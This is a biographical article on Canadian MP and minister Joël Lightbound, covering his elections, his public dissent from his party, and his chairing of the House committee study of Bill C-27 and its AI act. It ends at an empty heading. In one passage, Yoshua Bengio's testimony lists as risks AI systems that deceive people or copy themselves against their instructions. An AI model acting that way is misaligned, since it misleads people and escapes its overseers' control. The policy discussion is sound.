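# Joël Lightbound: lawyer, Member of Parliament, industry committee chair and federal minister

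## Legal training, elections and work as parliamentary secretary

Joël Lightbound, born in 1988, is a Canadian lawyer and Liberal politician who has represented Louis-Hébert, in the south of Quebec City, in the House of Commons since October 2015. He joined Prime Minister Mark Carney's cabinet in May 2025 as Minister of Government Transformation, Public Works and Procurement. Since December 2025 he has also been Quebec lieutenant, the minister who speaks for the federal government in Quebec and for Quebec's interests in cabinet. Before he became a minister, he chaired the House committee that studied Canada's proposed law on artificial intelligence.

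*The Honourable Joël Lightbound* (House of Commons) gives the ministerial title in that form. Some accounts use "Public Services" instead of "Public Works", after the department he heads, Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), which buys goods and services for the federal government. The minister is also Receiver General for Canada, responsible for the money the government takes in and pays out. Lightbound was still minister on 30 November 2026, when *'Digital transformation' office to make federal sites more user-friendly* (Morrison, 2026) reported on his plans for federal websites.

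Canada's House of Commons has 343 members, one for each electoral district, or riding. The candidate with the most votes in a riding wins, even without a majority. A party's members of Parliament form its caucus, and regional groups within it, such as the Quebec Liberals, are also called caucuses. The prime minister chooses the cabinet almost entirely from the party's members of Parliament. Cabinet ministers run the departments and settle government policy together. A parliamentary secretary is a member appointed to assist a minister, often by answering for the minister in the House, and does not sit in cabinet. Standing committees are permanent groups of members from several parties. Each committee covers its own field, hears witnesses and examines bills in detail.

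### Law school and legal practice

Joël Lightbound was born in Toronto and grew up in Sainte-Foy, which was a separate city until it merged into Quebec City in 2002 and is now the core of his riding. According to the biography on his parliamentary website, he attended two local schools, De Rochebelle and Champlain St. Lawrence, a college for students between secondary school and university. He was president of the college's student association and in 2008 won its Cardinal Roy Trophy for leadership and academic results. He also represented Quebec at a youth parliament of French-speaking countries in Libreville, Gabon.

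He then studied law at McGill University in Montreal, where he earned degrees in civil law and common law. Both are useful in Quebec. The province's private law, which covers matters such as contracts and property, follows a civil code in the French tradition, while the other provinces use judge-made common law inherited from England. Criminal law and most of the law governing public bodies are based on common law throughout Canada, so a Quebec lawyer who deals with the federal government works with both systems.

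At McGill he competed in the Laskin, a national moot (mock appeal) in administrative and constitutional law. His team won the awards for best team and best factum (written argument), and came second among the pairs of speakers. He was also vice-president of a confederation of civil-law students' associations.

From 2011 to 2013 he worked in the labour, employment and human rights section of the law firm Fasken Martineau DuMoulin in Montreal, first as a student and intern and then as a lawyer. In late 2013 he left for Quebec City to seek the Liberal nomination. He practised law in the area while working on a master's degree in information technology law, specializing in internet privacy. He does not list the master's among his completed degrees.

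Accounts of Lightbound's legal specialty differ. The Liberal Party of Canada's *Biography* describes him as a lawyer in employment, labour and human rights law, which matches the section he worked in at Fasken. Others describe him as an immigration lawyer in the Quebec City area. These accounts could both be right, since they may refer to different jobs in different cities. Lightbound names the field of his Montreal work but not that of the practice that followed. His labour and employment work is better documented. If he did practise immigration law, he did so between late 2013 and the 2015 election.

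### Four elections in Louis-Hébert

In a National Post profile, *Joël Lightbound, Carney's new pick as Quebec lieutenant, has a long history*, Lévesque (2025) calls Lightbound's departure from the Montreal firm a gamble. Earlier results in Louis-Hébert support that description. The Liberals had come fourth there at the previous election, in 2011, with 13.4% of the vote. Between 1993 and 2015, seven members in a row also served only one term each: four from the Bloc Québécois, which runs only in Quebec and supports its independence, and one each from the Liberals, the Conservatives and the New Democratic Party (NDP), which is to the left of the Liberals.

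Local Liberals chose him as their candidate at a meeting in a Sainte-Foy hotel on 6 August 2015, according to the QCT's *Joël Lightbound* (2015). That was nearly two years after his return and about ten weeks before the vote. He has won the riding four times since.

| Election | Lightbound's votes | Share | Runner-up | Runner-up's votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 21,516 | 34.8% | Jean-Pierre Asselin, Conservative | 16,789 | 4,727 |
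| 2019 | 25,140 | 40.5% | Christian Hébert, Bloc Québécois | 17,375 | 7,765 |
| 2021 | 22,933 | 38.3% | Marc Dean, Bloc Québécois | 16,247 | 6,686 |
| 2025 | 33,512 | 55.4% | Valérie Savard, Bloc Québécois | 12,897 | 20,615 |

Lightbound's first win owed a good deal to a divided field. Elections Canada's official count, *Forty-second general election 2015*, gives the Conservative, Asselin, 27.2%, the sitting NDP member, Denis Blanchette, 20.8%, and the Bloc candidate 14.4%. Almost two in three voters chose someone other than Lightbound. The NDP's share had fallen by about 18 points since 2011 and the Liberals' had risen by about 21, in an election that gave Justin Trudeau a majority government. Lightbound spent about $62,000 on the campaign, less than either Asselin or Blanchette.

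In 2019 the Bloc became Lightbound's main opponent, nearly doubling its vote in the riding while the Conservatives lost almost 6,000 votes and the NDP about 8,000. Elections Canada's *Forty-third general election 2019* puts his lead at 12.5 points, up from 7.7. In the neighbouring riding of Québec, the Liberal minister Jean-Yves Duclos kept his seat by only 325 votes over the Bloc. Lightbound was the first member since 1988 to win re-election in Louis-Hébert, and Global News (2021) called the result a breakthrough for a riding that four parties had held since the turn of the century.

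Lightbound's support fell only in the 2021 election, when he received 2,207 fewer votes than in 2019. The Conservatives recovered from 17.6% to 24.0%, while the Bloc declined slightly. Elections Canada's *Forty-fourth general election 2021* shows the two parties only three points apart. Because they split the opposition vote so evenly, 38.3% was enough to give him an 11-point lead.

In April 2025, Lightbound no longer needed a divided opposition vote to win. Elections Canada's *Forty-fifth general election 2025* gives him more votes than all his opponents combined and a margin three times that of 2021. Nobody had won a majority of the vote in Louis-Hébert since 1993, and no Liberal had done so since 1980. The riding had lost a strip on its eastern side, but recounting the 2021 votes within the new boundaries gives the Liberals 38.2%, almost exactly what they had before, so the boundary change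 does not explain the jump.

The 2025 election was the first since Lightbound publicly broke with the government over pandemic policy in 2022, but little of his 17-point gain seems to have been his own doing. Elections Canada's figures show that between 2021 and 2025 the Liberal share also rose by about 15 points in neighbouring Louis-Saint-Laurent and about 14 in Portneuf—Jacques-Cartier, though the Conservatives kept both seats. The comparison is rough, because boundaries moved and candidates changed, but it leaves perhaps two or three points that could be credited to him personally. His spending is also consistent with a small personal effect, since the 2025 campaign, at about $46,000, was the cheapest of his four.

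The level of Lightbound's vote is clearer evidence of his personal standing than its growth. In 2021 he took 38.3%, while the Liberal candidates in those two ridings took 17.5% and 15.4%. Some of that gap must reflect differences between voters in Sainte-Foy and those in the outer suburbs, and election returns cannot separate that effect from his personal standing.

### The ethics committee and three secretary posts

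In his first term, Lightbound was a vice-chair of the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, which deals with the public's right to see government records, the protection of personal information, and conflicts of interest among public office holders. House rules reserve the committee's chair for the official opposition, so vice-chair was the highest post a Liberal could hold there while the Liberals governed. It was also the early assignment closest to his master's work on internet privacy, less than two years before. The Liberal Party of Canada also lists him as a former member of the committees on official languages and on public safety and national security.

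He then worked outside that field for almost five years, in three posts as parliamentary secretary. On 30 January 2017 he became parliamentary secretary to the Minister of Health, Jane Philpott. In Canada the provinces run the hospitals, while the federal department approves drugs, sets national conditions and transfers money. Ginette Petitpas Taylor replaced Philpott that summer, so he served two ministers in under eight months.

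On 19 September 2017 he moved to Finance, replacing Petitpas Taylor, who had been promoted. He worked there under Bill Morneau until December 2019. It was the longest of his three appointments, and he won his first re-election during it.

Lightbound's last post as parliamentary secretary, from 12 December 2019 to 26 October 2021, was with Bill Blair, the Minister of Public Safety and Emergency Preparedness, whose department oversees the federal police, border agency and prisons. Blair had succeeded Lightbound as parliamentary secretary for health in 2017 and had since joined cabinet.

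Lightbound was not promoted with him. According to Lévesque, this was because Lightbound and Duclos were the only Liberals from the Quebec City region, and Duclos sat in cabinet throughout the Trudeau years, which left no place for a second minister from the same city. The explanation is plausible, because Canadian prime ministers try to spread cabinet seats across the regions. It also fits what happened in 2025, when Carney left Duclos out of his cabinet after the election and brought Lightbound in. But Carney dropped many of Trudeau's ministers at the same time, and Lightbound had backed him for the party leadership, so the vacancy in Quebec City was not Lightbound's only advantage.

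Lightbound held the Public Safety post throughout the first year and a half of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the border agency was enforcing the government's travel restrictions. He was therefore a junior member of the team whose policies he publicly criticised in February 2022, less than four months after leaving the post.

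## Public disagreements with his own party

The February 2022 press conference made Lightbound known across Canada, but he also publicly disagreed with his own party before and after it. He marched against his government's shipbuilding contracts in 2017, voted to cut Canada's ties with the monarchy in October 2022, and called for Justin Trudeau's resignation in December 2024. The risk he took each time depended on the post he held.

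### How far party discipline binds a member

Canadian members of Parliament are legally free to vote against their party. Pressure to vote with it comes from the leader, who can expel a member from caucus or refuse to approve their candidacy at the next election, and from the whip, a member whose job is to get colleagues to turn up and vote as the leadership wants. Discipline is tightest on confidence votes, such as those on the budget, because a government that loses one must resign or seek an election. On other matters, a backbencher (a member with no government post) can usually dissent and stay in caucus, but may be passed over for promotion.

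A parliamentary secretary has more to lose, because the prime minister appoints parliamentary secretaries and can dismiss them at any time. Ministers have the least freedom, because they can argue against a decision inside cabinet, but once cabinet has decided, they must defend it in public or resign. Marc Miller, then immigration minister, told reporters in December 2024 that for a minister, confidence in the prime minister "is not optional", according to the Saskatchewan news site paNOW. Steven Guilbeault resigned from cabinet in 2025 over Ottawa's pipeline deal with Alberta, and Lightbound succeeded him as Quebec lieutenant.

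### The Davie shipyard march

On 3 December 2017, hundreds of people marched in Lévis, across the St. Lawrence River from Quebec City, to support workers at the Davie shipyard. A regional council of the CSN, a Quebec union federation, organised the march with Davie. The marchers' grievance dated from 2011, when a Conservative government awarded $33 billion in work to two other yards, Seaspan in British Columbia and Irving in Nova Scotia. CSN's *Le premier ministre Trudeau ne peut plus nous ignorer* describes Davie's share as crumbs. Those awards became the core of the National Shipbuilding Strategy, the federal plan to build naval and coast guard ships in Canada.

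More recently, Davie had converted a container ship, the Asterix, into a navy supply ship, and its workers expected an order for a second. People marched in support of the workers after the Canadian forces said a second ship was not needed. The yard had already given notice to 113 workers, and up to 800 could lose their jobs by Christmas, according to Global News' *Quebec premier joins protest in support of Davie shipyard workers* (2017). Quebec's premier, Philippe Couillard, marched alongside his political opponents and asked for the province's "fair share". Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, responded from Montreal that the federal government could not "artificially create a need for something that doesn't exist", though its review of future needs might bring Davie other work.

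Lightbound was the only representative of the governing party to march, according to Lévesque. He told the protesters that he understood their concerns and would help them revive shipbuilding in Quebec. Frédérick Boisvert, then Davie's vice-president of public affairs, remembered people being astonished when Lightbound appeared. Jean-Yves Duclos, the region's other Liberal, shared the frustration but could not voice it because he sat in cabinet. "I encouraged him," Duclos recalled. This account relies on Boisvert's and Duclos's memories eight years later, and the CSN's list of politicians at the march does not include Lightbound. But both men were well placed to know, and Duclos had no obvious reason to invent his own part in a protest against a government he served.

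Lightbound was taking more of a risk than an ordinary first-term backbencher would have, because he had been parliamentary secretary to the finance minister for less than three months and the marchers wanted federal money. He still kept the post for another two years, and he defended the government's record on the shipyard in the House. In a statement of 22 March 2019, reproduced by openparliament.ca (2019), he said that Davie had received none of the contracts under the Conservatives and 15% of their value since the Liberals took office. He directed the comparison at Steven Blaney, a former Conservative cabinet minister who had also joined the 2017 march.

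About 18 months after the march, the government began choosing a third yard for the strategy. Davie formally joined in 2023. Trudeau told the House that April that the agreement represented $21 billion in economic benefits and 4,500 jobs in the Quebec City region, according to openparliament.ca. By then, Davie was designing six icebreakers and a polar icebreaker for the Canadian Coast Guard.

Accounts differ on how much of this was Lightbound's work. Boisvert says that he "fought ferociously inside government". Duclos describes a group effort, in which he and Lightbound rallied the rest of the Quebec caucus and together pressed the government to open the strategy. The Conservatives also claim some credit. Pierre Paul-Hus, a member from the Quebec City area, writes that he and Blaney pressed the new Liberal government to leave the Asterix contract with Davie. Duclos's version is the most convincing,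 because a change this large needed cabinet's agreement and Lightbound was not in cabinet. The premier, the unions and the company were also pressing for the change. The Government of Canada's *Minister Lightbound visits Chantier Davie as part of the shipyard’s 200th anniversary* (2025) records that he returned to the yard for the anniversary in June 2025, by then as the minister in charge of procurement.

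### The press conference of 8 February 2022

In late January 2022, truckers and other protesters calling themselves the Freedom Convoy parked in front of Parliament and demanded an end to vaccine mandates and other public health orders. Some of their leaders later demanded the government's removal. On the protest's twelfth day, while cabinet was meeting, Lightbound held a press conference on Parliament Hill. He chaired the Quebec Liberal caucus and the House industry committee but no longer held a government post.

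Above all, he accused his party of turning public health into a political weapon. He said that "both the tone and the policies" of his government had changed drastically since the last election campaign, according to CBC's *Liberal MP accuses his own government of 'politicized' approach to the pandemic*. Trudeau had called that election in the summer of 2021, and vaccine mandates were a divisive campaign issue, according to Fortune (2025). Lightbound said he had been uncomfortable at the time, but that his views really shifted when the Omicron variant arrived. He feared that people would stop trusting public health institutions, and he included provincial governments in his criticism.

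He also talked about who was being harmed, citing divided families, workers who had lost their jobs because they refused vaccination, and pediatricians' worries about mental health. He said hundreds of people had written to him, most of them vaccinated and with no connection to the protest. His best-remembered line, in French, was that not everyone could earn a living on a MacBook at the cottage.

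Lightbound also criticized the vaccine requirement for cross-border truckers, saying it went against recent advice from the World Health Organization, which had recommended dropping many border measures because they did not stop Omicron from spreading. He said the government had given no figures for what it hoped to achieve. He pointed out that Ireland and Spain were lifting their restrictions with lower vaccination rates than Canada's, according to *Liberal MP breaks ranks with party on COVID-19* (2022), a Canadian Press report carried in Pique Newsmagazine.

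Thomson (2022), in *PM defends vaccine mandates after Liberal MP criticizes government's "divisive" approach*, and The Canadian Press' *Liberal MP Joel Lightbound calls out Trudeau government for 'divisive' COVID policies* (2022) list what he wanted from Ottawa:

- measurable criteria for the restrictions, such as a threshold for hospitalizations
- publication of the studies and scientific advice behind them
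- a clear road map for lifting them
- a fresh look at the vaccine mandates for travellers and civil servants
- an early start to talks with the provinces on the Canada Health Transfer, the main federal payment towards their health care

The last item is relevant because governments defended restrictions largely as a way to protect overloaded hospitals, which are a provincial responsibility.

Lightbound agreed with the government that it was time for the convoy protesters to leave, and he condemned the Nazi symbols and Confederate flags among them. He said that far-right groups that had tried to attach themselves to the protest had threatened him over the years. But he criticized Trudeau for treating the protesters as if they were all the same, when he believed some had "legitimate concerns".

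Trudeau replied that afternoon that he understood the frustration, but that "mandates are the way to avoid further restrictions". He credited vaccination with lower death rates and a quicker economic recovery than elsewhere. He did not respond to the charge of politicizing the pandemic, according to CTV News' *Liberal MP breaks ranks over pandemic policies*. He also did not address the trucker rule specifically, and evidence that vaccination had saved lives could not show what that one border requirement was adding by February 2022.

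Duclos, by then health minister, gave a fuller and friendlier answer in the same room three days later. In the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Remarks from the Minister of Health on COVID-19, Feb 11, 2022* (2022), he expressed "friendship, esteem and affection" for Lightbound and called open debate healthy. He accepted that vaccination only partly prevented the spread of Omicron, and based his defence on its ability to prevent severe illness and so keep hospitals working. He promised news on the border measures "very soon", but did not set the kind of threshold Lightbound had asked for.

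Other Liberals accused him of scoring in his own team's net. Lightbound had said that he was alone in speaking publicly but that others "within our ranks" felt the same to varying degrees (Komsic, 2022, *Liberal MP Speaks Out Against Federal COVID-19 Mandates, Measures*). Before speaking out, he had taken his concerns to Trudeau in caucus.

The opposition immediately cited his remarks. Candice Bergen, the interim Conservative leader, told the House that the chair of the Quebec Liberal caucus wanted to "end the mandates", though he had only asked for them to be re-evaluated. His call for a road map was close to a Conservative motion that month, recorded by the House of Commons, for a plan to lift all federal mandates and restrictions. The Senate of Canada's *COVID-19 Strategy and Partisanship* (2022) records that a Conservative in the Senate described him as a witness who had helped to devise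 a partisan strategy behind closed doors. Press reports of his remarks do not support that description. He had complained about his party's tone and policies but had not claimed to have helped plan them.

Lightbound resigned as chair of the Quebec caucus the same afternoon. Steven MacKinnon, the chief government whip, accepted the resignation after speaking with him and said that Lightbound had "expressed clear confidence in the government" and would stay in the Liberal caucus. It is unclear whether MacKinnon asked him to resign, but it would have been awkward for Lightbound to speak for Quebec's Liberals while opposing a policy most of them defended. He remained chair of the industry committee.

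Lightbound had never held a cabinet post at the time of the 2022 dispute. He had been a parliamentary secretary, an appointment that ended in October 2021. Pratka (2025), in *Lightbound joins Carney’s first full cabinet*, wrongly calls him a former secretary of state for emergency preparedness who left cabinet in 2022 over the dispute, but correctly describes his 2025 appointment as his first ministerial post.

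There is little reason to credit Lightbound with the easing of restrictions that followed. Saskatchewan announced the end of its vaccine passport on the day he spoke, Quebec laid out a plan to lift most of its measures by mid-March, and Duclos's review of the border rules was under way within days. The convoy stayed in Ottawa for about three weeks, until Trudeau used emergency powers to clear it.

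### The vote on the monarchy

On 26 October 2022, Lightbound voted for a motion from Bloc Québécois leader Yves-François Blanchet. The motion stated that Canada is a democratic state and that the House of Commons believes in equality for all. It asked the House to declare its wish to "sever ties between the Canadian State and the British monarchy", and the government to act on that wish. The House rejected the motion by 266 votes to 44.

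Lightbound was the only Liberal to vote in favour. openparliament.ca's *Vote #199* (2022) lists 31 Bloc members, ten New Democrats, a Green and an independent who also voted yes. Twelve Liberals did not vote, including the Speaker, who votes only to break a tie. Duclos and Trudeau voted no.

CTV News' *Bloc Quebecois to force vote on severing Canada's ties with monarchy* reported that Blanchet objected to having to swear allegiance to "a foreign king who is also a religious leader" in order to take his seat. News coverage named Lightbound among the supporters without quoting him, and his vote alone does not show that he shared Blanchet's reasons.

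Critics mostly faulted the Bloc for using one of its few opposition days, when an opposition party chooses the subject of debate, on a question they thought most Canadians were not concerned about. Trudeau said that Quebecers cared more about inflation and grocery prices than about reopening the constitution. Even if the motion had passed, it would have changed nothing by itself, since abolishing the monarchy requires the consent of the House, the Senate and all ten provinces, according to CTV News' *Bloc Quebecois motion to sever ties with monarchy fails*. Lightbound therefore risked little by breaking ranks, as he had no government post to lose and could not affect the result. He went on chairing the industry committee.

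### The call for Trudeau to resign

By December 2024, dissent was common among Liberals. On 16 December, Chrystia Freeland, the finance minister, resigned after Trudeau told her he no longer wanted her in that job. Lightbound first responded that he had been loyal but that "loyalty is not a one-way street", and that Trudeau should reflect on his future, according to CTV News' *Fall sitting bookended by Liberal byelection losses* (2024). He did not ask Trudeau to leave in that first response.

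Within days, Lightbound publicly called on Trudeau to step down as leader. He criticised many of the prime minister's decisions and said Trudeau had not been listening to caucus in recent months. Anthony Housefather, a Liberal member from the Montreal area, argued that if Trudeau stayed, voters would focus only on him in the coming election. Lightbound's complaint was closer to his own from 2022, when he had raised his concerns inside caucus before going public.

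Many other Liberals agreed with Lightbound this time. By 22 December, more than 20 Liberal members had publicly asked Trudeau to resign, according to Bloomberg's *Liberal push to oust Trudeau gains steam in Ontario, CBC says* (2024). Over the winter break, the Quebec caucus, which Lightbound had once chaired, became the third regional caucus to reach the same conclusion, as Global News' *Quebec Liberal caucus calling for Trudeau to resign, adding to pressure* (2025) reported. Trudeau announced on 6 January 2025 that he would step down. Freeland's departure had made the revolt much larger, and Lightbound's chances of promotion under Trudeau had been poor for years, so he gave up little by joining it.

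He then supported Mark Carney in the race to replace Trudeau, and Carney brought him into cabinet that May. As a minister, Lightbound has since been under the same constraint that kept Duclos away from the Davie march.

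## Chairing the industry committee's study of Canada's AI bill

Lightbound became chair of the House industry committee, INDU, on 14 December 2021, seven weeks after his last post as parliamentary secretary ended. Bernard Généreux, a Conservative from eastern Quebec, nominated him, and he ran unopposed. House rules require the chair to come from the governing party, so Généreux could not have nominated a fellow Conservative. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 001* (2021), Lightbound called the vote one of the easiest elections of his career and promised to be "polite, respectful, and even-handed". He still held the post when Bill C-27 reached the committee.

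### What a chair can decide

The industry committee's chair opens and closes meetings, decides who speaks next and rules on whether a motion is in order. The chair also works with the clerk, the committee's non-partisan official, to invite witnesses and fill the calendar. The members decide by majority vote what to study, and a subcommittee of the chair and one member from each recognized party plans the agenda. The parties question witnesses in a fixed order, and the committee's rules set aside no time for the chair's own questions.

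Chairs of House committees usually vote only to break a tie, as a Commons clerk explained in 2022, according to openparliament.ca. In 2024 the industry committee had twelve members: six Liberals including Lightbound, four Conservatives, one member of the Bloc Québécois and one New Democrat. Since Lightbound did not normally vote, the three opposition parties could outvote the Liberals 6–5 whenever they agreed. He would have a tie to break only if someone was absent or abstained, because there were eleven other members.

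### What the AI act would have done

Bill C-27, which the government introduced in June 2022, contained three acts. One would have replaced Canada's privacy law for businesses, and another would have created a tribunal to hear appeals from the federal privacy commissioner's decisions. The third was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, or AIDA. Michael Walsh, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that AIDA would have banned some conduct likely to cause serious harm and set common requirements for AI systems traded across provincial or national borders.

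Most of AIDA's duties applied to "high-impact" systems. A company responsible for one would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results, check that its precautions worked, and publish a plain-language description of the system. It would also have had to notify the minister if the system caused serious harm or was likely to.

However, the bill left the definition of "high-impact", along with much else, to later regulations, which the government never published, according to DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025). The industry department gave examples in a companion document, including hiring systems, biometric identification, systems that influence behaviour, and autonomous vehicles, according to the AI Safety Gov Tracker.

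AIDA also provided for an AI and data commissioner within the industry department to help enforce the act. Critics saw a conflict of interest because the department also funded and promoted the AI industry.

François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, told INDU on 26 September 2023 that he would amend the bill, but he did not bring the wording. Two days later the committee voted to order him to produce it. In October it issued another order, this time with a deadline for the privacy and tribunal amendments. The text of the AIDA amendments did not arrive until 28 November, 17 months after the bill was introduced, according to Gowling WLG's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments* on Mondaq.

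The amendments listed classes of high-impact systems in a schedule to the act. They also added obligations for general-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots, which people can use for many different tasks. Other changes clarified who was responsible at each stage of building and supplying an AI system, brought the act closer to other countries' rules, and strengthened the commissioner's role.

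### The hearings and Yoshua Bengio's testimony

The House referred Bill C-27 to INDU on 24 April 2023. The study began in September with Champagne's appearance, and the last witnesses testified on 14 February 2024. Mondaq counts 69 witnesses: 20 from industry, 18 scholars, 17 lawyers and 14 government officials. Harm from AI was the issue discussed most often, in 65% of the committee's meetings on the bill, while the proposed privacy tribunal came up in 60%.

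At one hearing, on 5 February 2024, four witnesses joined by video, and Lightbound gave each five minutes for an opening statement before the parties' questions. INDU's *Evidence, Number 108* (2024) shows that all four wanted a law on AI but each wanted changes to the bill.

Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at McGill University, said AIDA defined harm too narrowly. It covered physical, psychological, property and economic harm to individuals, but not harm to groups or to democracy. His example was misinformation that polarizes voters, which does real damage that is hard to trace to any one victim. He also wanted people to be able to sue for compensation, because a single regulator could not watch everything.

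Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, said the commissioner's office should be fully independent of the industry department and have the power to impose fines. She also wanted companies to assess their systems' effects on human rights. Elissa Strome, who ran Canada's national AI research strategy at the institute CIFAR, called for speed, flexible rules and more public money for regulators and computing power.

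The best-known witness was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and scientific director of Mila, the Montreal research institute, who also co-chaired the government's advisory committee on AI. He told MPs that AI could surpass humans within two decades, possibly within a few years, and that Canada was not ready. He urged them to pass AIDA quickly and adapt its regulations later, arguing that an imperfect law was better than no law or one that came too late.

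Bengio also thought that AIDA was too slow as drafted, since it would be about two years before anyone could enforce it. He proposed requirements that would apply as soon as the bill became law, beginning with a registry. Developers of systems above a certain level of capability would report their safety measures and test results to the government. A regulator could then use this information to set conditions for permits. Developers who could afford to spend billions on a system would have to show that it was safe.

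Bengio wanted the list of high-impact systems to include those that pose threats to national security and society, such as systems that could help people design weapons or cyberattacks, deceive people as skillfully as a human can, or copy themselves against their instructions. He also wanted developers to have to register a system and demonstrate its safety before they finished training it, and again before release. He said that AIDA did not seem to address risks that arose so early.

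Rick Perkins, the Conservatives' lead member on the bill, asked whether the new rules for general-purpose systems went too far. A company in his Nova Scotia riding was training AI to tell scallops from surf clams, which he considered a matter of business efficiency. Bengio replied that it was very important to cover general-purpose systems. A tool trained only to sort shellfish has a single purpose, so Perkins's example was not a strong objection. But his broader worry that loose definitions would catch harmless business software was reasonable, because the bill had left its main category undefined for so long.

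### The case for withdrawing the AI act

Other critics, in joint letters copied to Lightbound, called the study rushed and asked for the act to be withdrawn or reworked. One witness likewise told the committee that AIDA needed "fundamental rethinking" if the government would not scrap it, start again or separate it from the privacy bill, and cited a petition on AI regulation with more than 8,000 signatures, according to openparliament.ca. Another witness, Ana Brandusescu, argued that consulting the public would drive innovation rather than hold it back, because people would say what was right for Canada.

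Bengio and these critics agreed that the text needed work but disagreed about whether to repair it before or after passage. Bengio's approach relied on the government to write good regulations promptly, and its record on AIDA gave little reason to expect that. The complaint about haste is also fair with regard to the amendments. Witnesses had the full AIDA text for only eleven weeks of hearings, interrupted by Parliament's winter recess, and many had already testified. But the critics' approach would have left Canada without a general AI law while the government started again.

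### How the bill stalled on its second clause

The committee began clause-by-clause study of the bill on 8 April 2024 (INDU, *Evidence, Number 116*, 2024). At this stage, a committee votes on amendments to each clause and then on the clause itself. It cannot change the bill's basic principle, which the House has already approved. When the committee finishes, the chair reports the bill to the House.

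Clause 2 contained the new privacy act and ran to more than 50 pages. The first amendment to it, from the government, passed 6–5. Lightbound congratulated the members and told them it was ["the first of 156 amendments on clause 2"](openparliament.ca).

Members then made slow progress. On 15 April they set aside an amendment from the New Democrat Brian Masse on the definition of anonymized data. They also ordered the industry department to hand over its deputy minister's notes for a speech on AI, according to INDU's minutes. On 22 May they agreed 11–0 on both a definition of sensitive personal information and an amendment about the term "significant impact". The minutes for that day also record the amendment that stopped the bill.

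Ryan Williams, a Conservative, proposed removing the tribunal from the privacy act, so that the privacy commissioner would impose fines directly and companies that objected would go to court. Conservatives considered the tribunal an extra layer of bureaucracy. The Bloc and the NDP also had doubts about it, so the government faced losing the vote 6–5. The committee was still debating the amendment when it paused the bill at the end of May, and took it up again in September.

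On 23 September the members unanimously agreed to spend two more meetings on the bill and then study credit card fees, to give the parties time to negotiate over the tribunal. They also agreed to return to the bill on 21 October and give it priority, but the minutes show that Perkins added the words "unless otherwise determined by the committee".

The committee spent most of the second of those meetings, on 26 September, on other matters. Perkins moved motions on a federal clean-technology fund and on subsidies for electric-vehicle batteries, and Lightbound sent the department's officials home. The minutes record no vote on the tribunal.

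By then, each side was accusing the other of obstruction. Champagne had told reporters the opposition had done everything it could to slow the bill down. Perkins replied that Liberals had spent five of the ten clause-by-clause meetings blocking a single amendment. Ryan Turnbull, the Liberal who spoke for the government on the committee, said the Liberals had been asking officials legitimate questions. Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc thought everyone was to blame, and described that day's battery debate as a filibuster too, according to INDU's *Evidence, Number 136* (2024).

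Perkins's argument about the tribunal is stronger, since the opposition had the votes to win and only the government gained from delay. But the bill had other problems. Mondaq reports that the committee had considered only eleven amendments by November 2024. If ten of those took the five meetings before the deadlock, the other 145 on clause 2 would have needed more than 70 meetings at the same pace. Members could have sped up by grouping or dropping amendments, but AIDA was in the last part of the bill. Masse said in September that the committee probably could not reach it in the time left.

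The committee did not return to the bill as planned. On 21 November, opposition members complained that they were still waiting for the government's compromise on the tribunal and AI. Turnbull said the government was working on options. Lightbound told them the committee would not resume Bill C-27 before January, according to INDU's *Evidence, Number 146* (2024).

On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced his resignation and the prorogation of Parliament, which ends a session and all its unfinished bills. Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform* (2025) confirms that this ended the clause-by-clause review. INDU had not finished clause 2, and it never reached AIDA's clauses or voted on the minister's amendments to them.

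### The clean-technology inquiry and other studies

Under Lightbound, INDU also produced a March 2022 report on the cost and availability of telecommunications, listed among the House of Commons' publications. In 2024 it took up mobile phone prices, foreign workers at a battery plant in Windsor, Ontario, and credit card fees (openparliament.ca, *Industry, Science and Technology Committee in 2024*, 2024). In late 2024 the House ordered it to study competition in electronic payments, and that study filled its calendar until Christmas.

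The most contentious inquiry concerned Sustainable Development Technology Canada (SDTC), a federally funded foundation that gave money to clean-technology companies. Members investigated its conflicts of interest and spending that the Auditor General had criticized. Soon after the tribunal debate began, the opposition interrupted it with a motion to summon Navdeep Bains, a former Liberal industry minister, and two others. The motion passed 6–5 over Liberal objections, according to the minutes. In September the opposition won another 6–5 vote, this one to obtain SDTC's funding agreements with the department.

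These motions used up time the committee had set aside for Bill C-27, but they did not create the disagreement over the tribunal. The SDTC dispute disrupted the government's timetable more in the House than in committee. National Magazine's *Death on the order paper* reports that Conservatives held up House business for much of the autumn over an order for documents about the foundation, and that few bills passed. Even if INDU had finished with Bill C-27 that autumn, the bill would still have had to pass a blocked House and then the Senate.

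### Lightbound's rulings and his own views

Lightbound's rulings went against both sides. When Perkins read out criticism of AIDA's effect on social media during the debate on amendments, Lightbound interrupted him for going into the substance of a schedule. On 26 September he let Perkins move a motion blaming Liberal members for the delay. Perkins had given no notice, but committee rules don't require it for motions about the business under discussion, and the meeting was still formally about Bill C-27.

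Garon suggested dropping that motion and having the clerk write to Champagne instead, asking him to be more careful in his public comments about the committee. Lightbound said the letter to Champagne, a minister from his own party, should come from him as chair, and all parties agreed. In November he also ruled against Turnbull, who had argued that a Conservative amendment repeated something the committee had already settled. Lightbound checked with the clerk and allowed the amendment because members had never formally voted on the earlier proposal.

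He had less control over the timetable. In April 2024 he was trying to fit in two appearances by Champagne on other subjects before the end of May. In November he scheduled four-hour meetings on two consecutive Mondays so that the committee could meet the House's December deadline for the payments study. He could add meeting time, but the members decided how to use it. That month they voted 6–5 to hear witnesses on a federal loan to the satellite company Telesat immediately after the payments study, over Liberal objections that Bill C-27 should come first.

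In his known remarks as chair, Lightbound gave no opinion of his own on AI or AIDA. He introduced Bengio and the other witnesses, kept time and called on the next speaker. His graduate work on internet privacy and his earlier place on the ethics committee suggest an interest in the bill's subject, but they do not indicate whether he thought the committee should pass, rewrite or drop AIDA.

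## Minister responsible for procurement and digital government

When Mark Carney appointed his first full cabinet on 13 May 2025, he put Lightbound in charge of PSPC, the procurement department, which also manages most of the government's office buildings. He also gave Lightbound a newly created job, government transformation, which had no large department of its own until September 2026, when Carney put him in charge of the government's shared technology.

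### Three ministers with a part in AI

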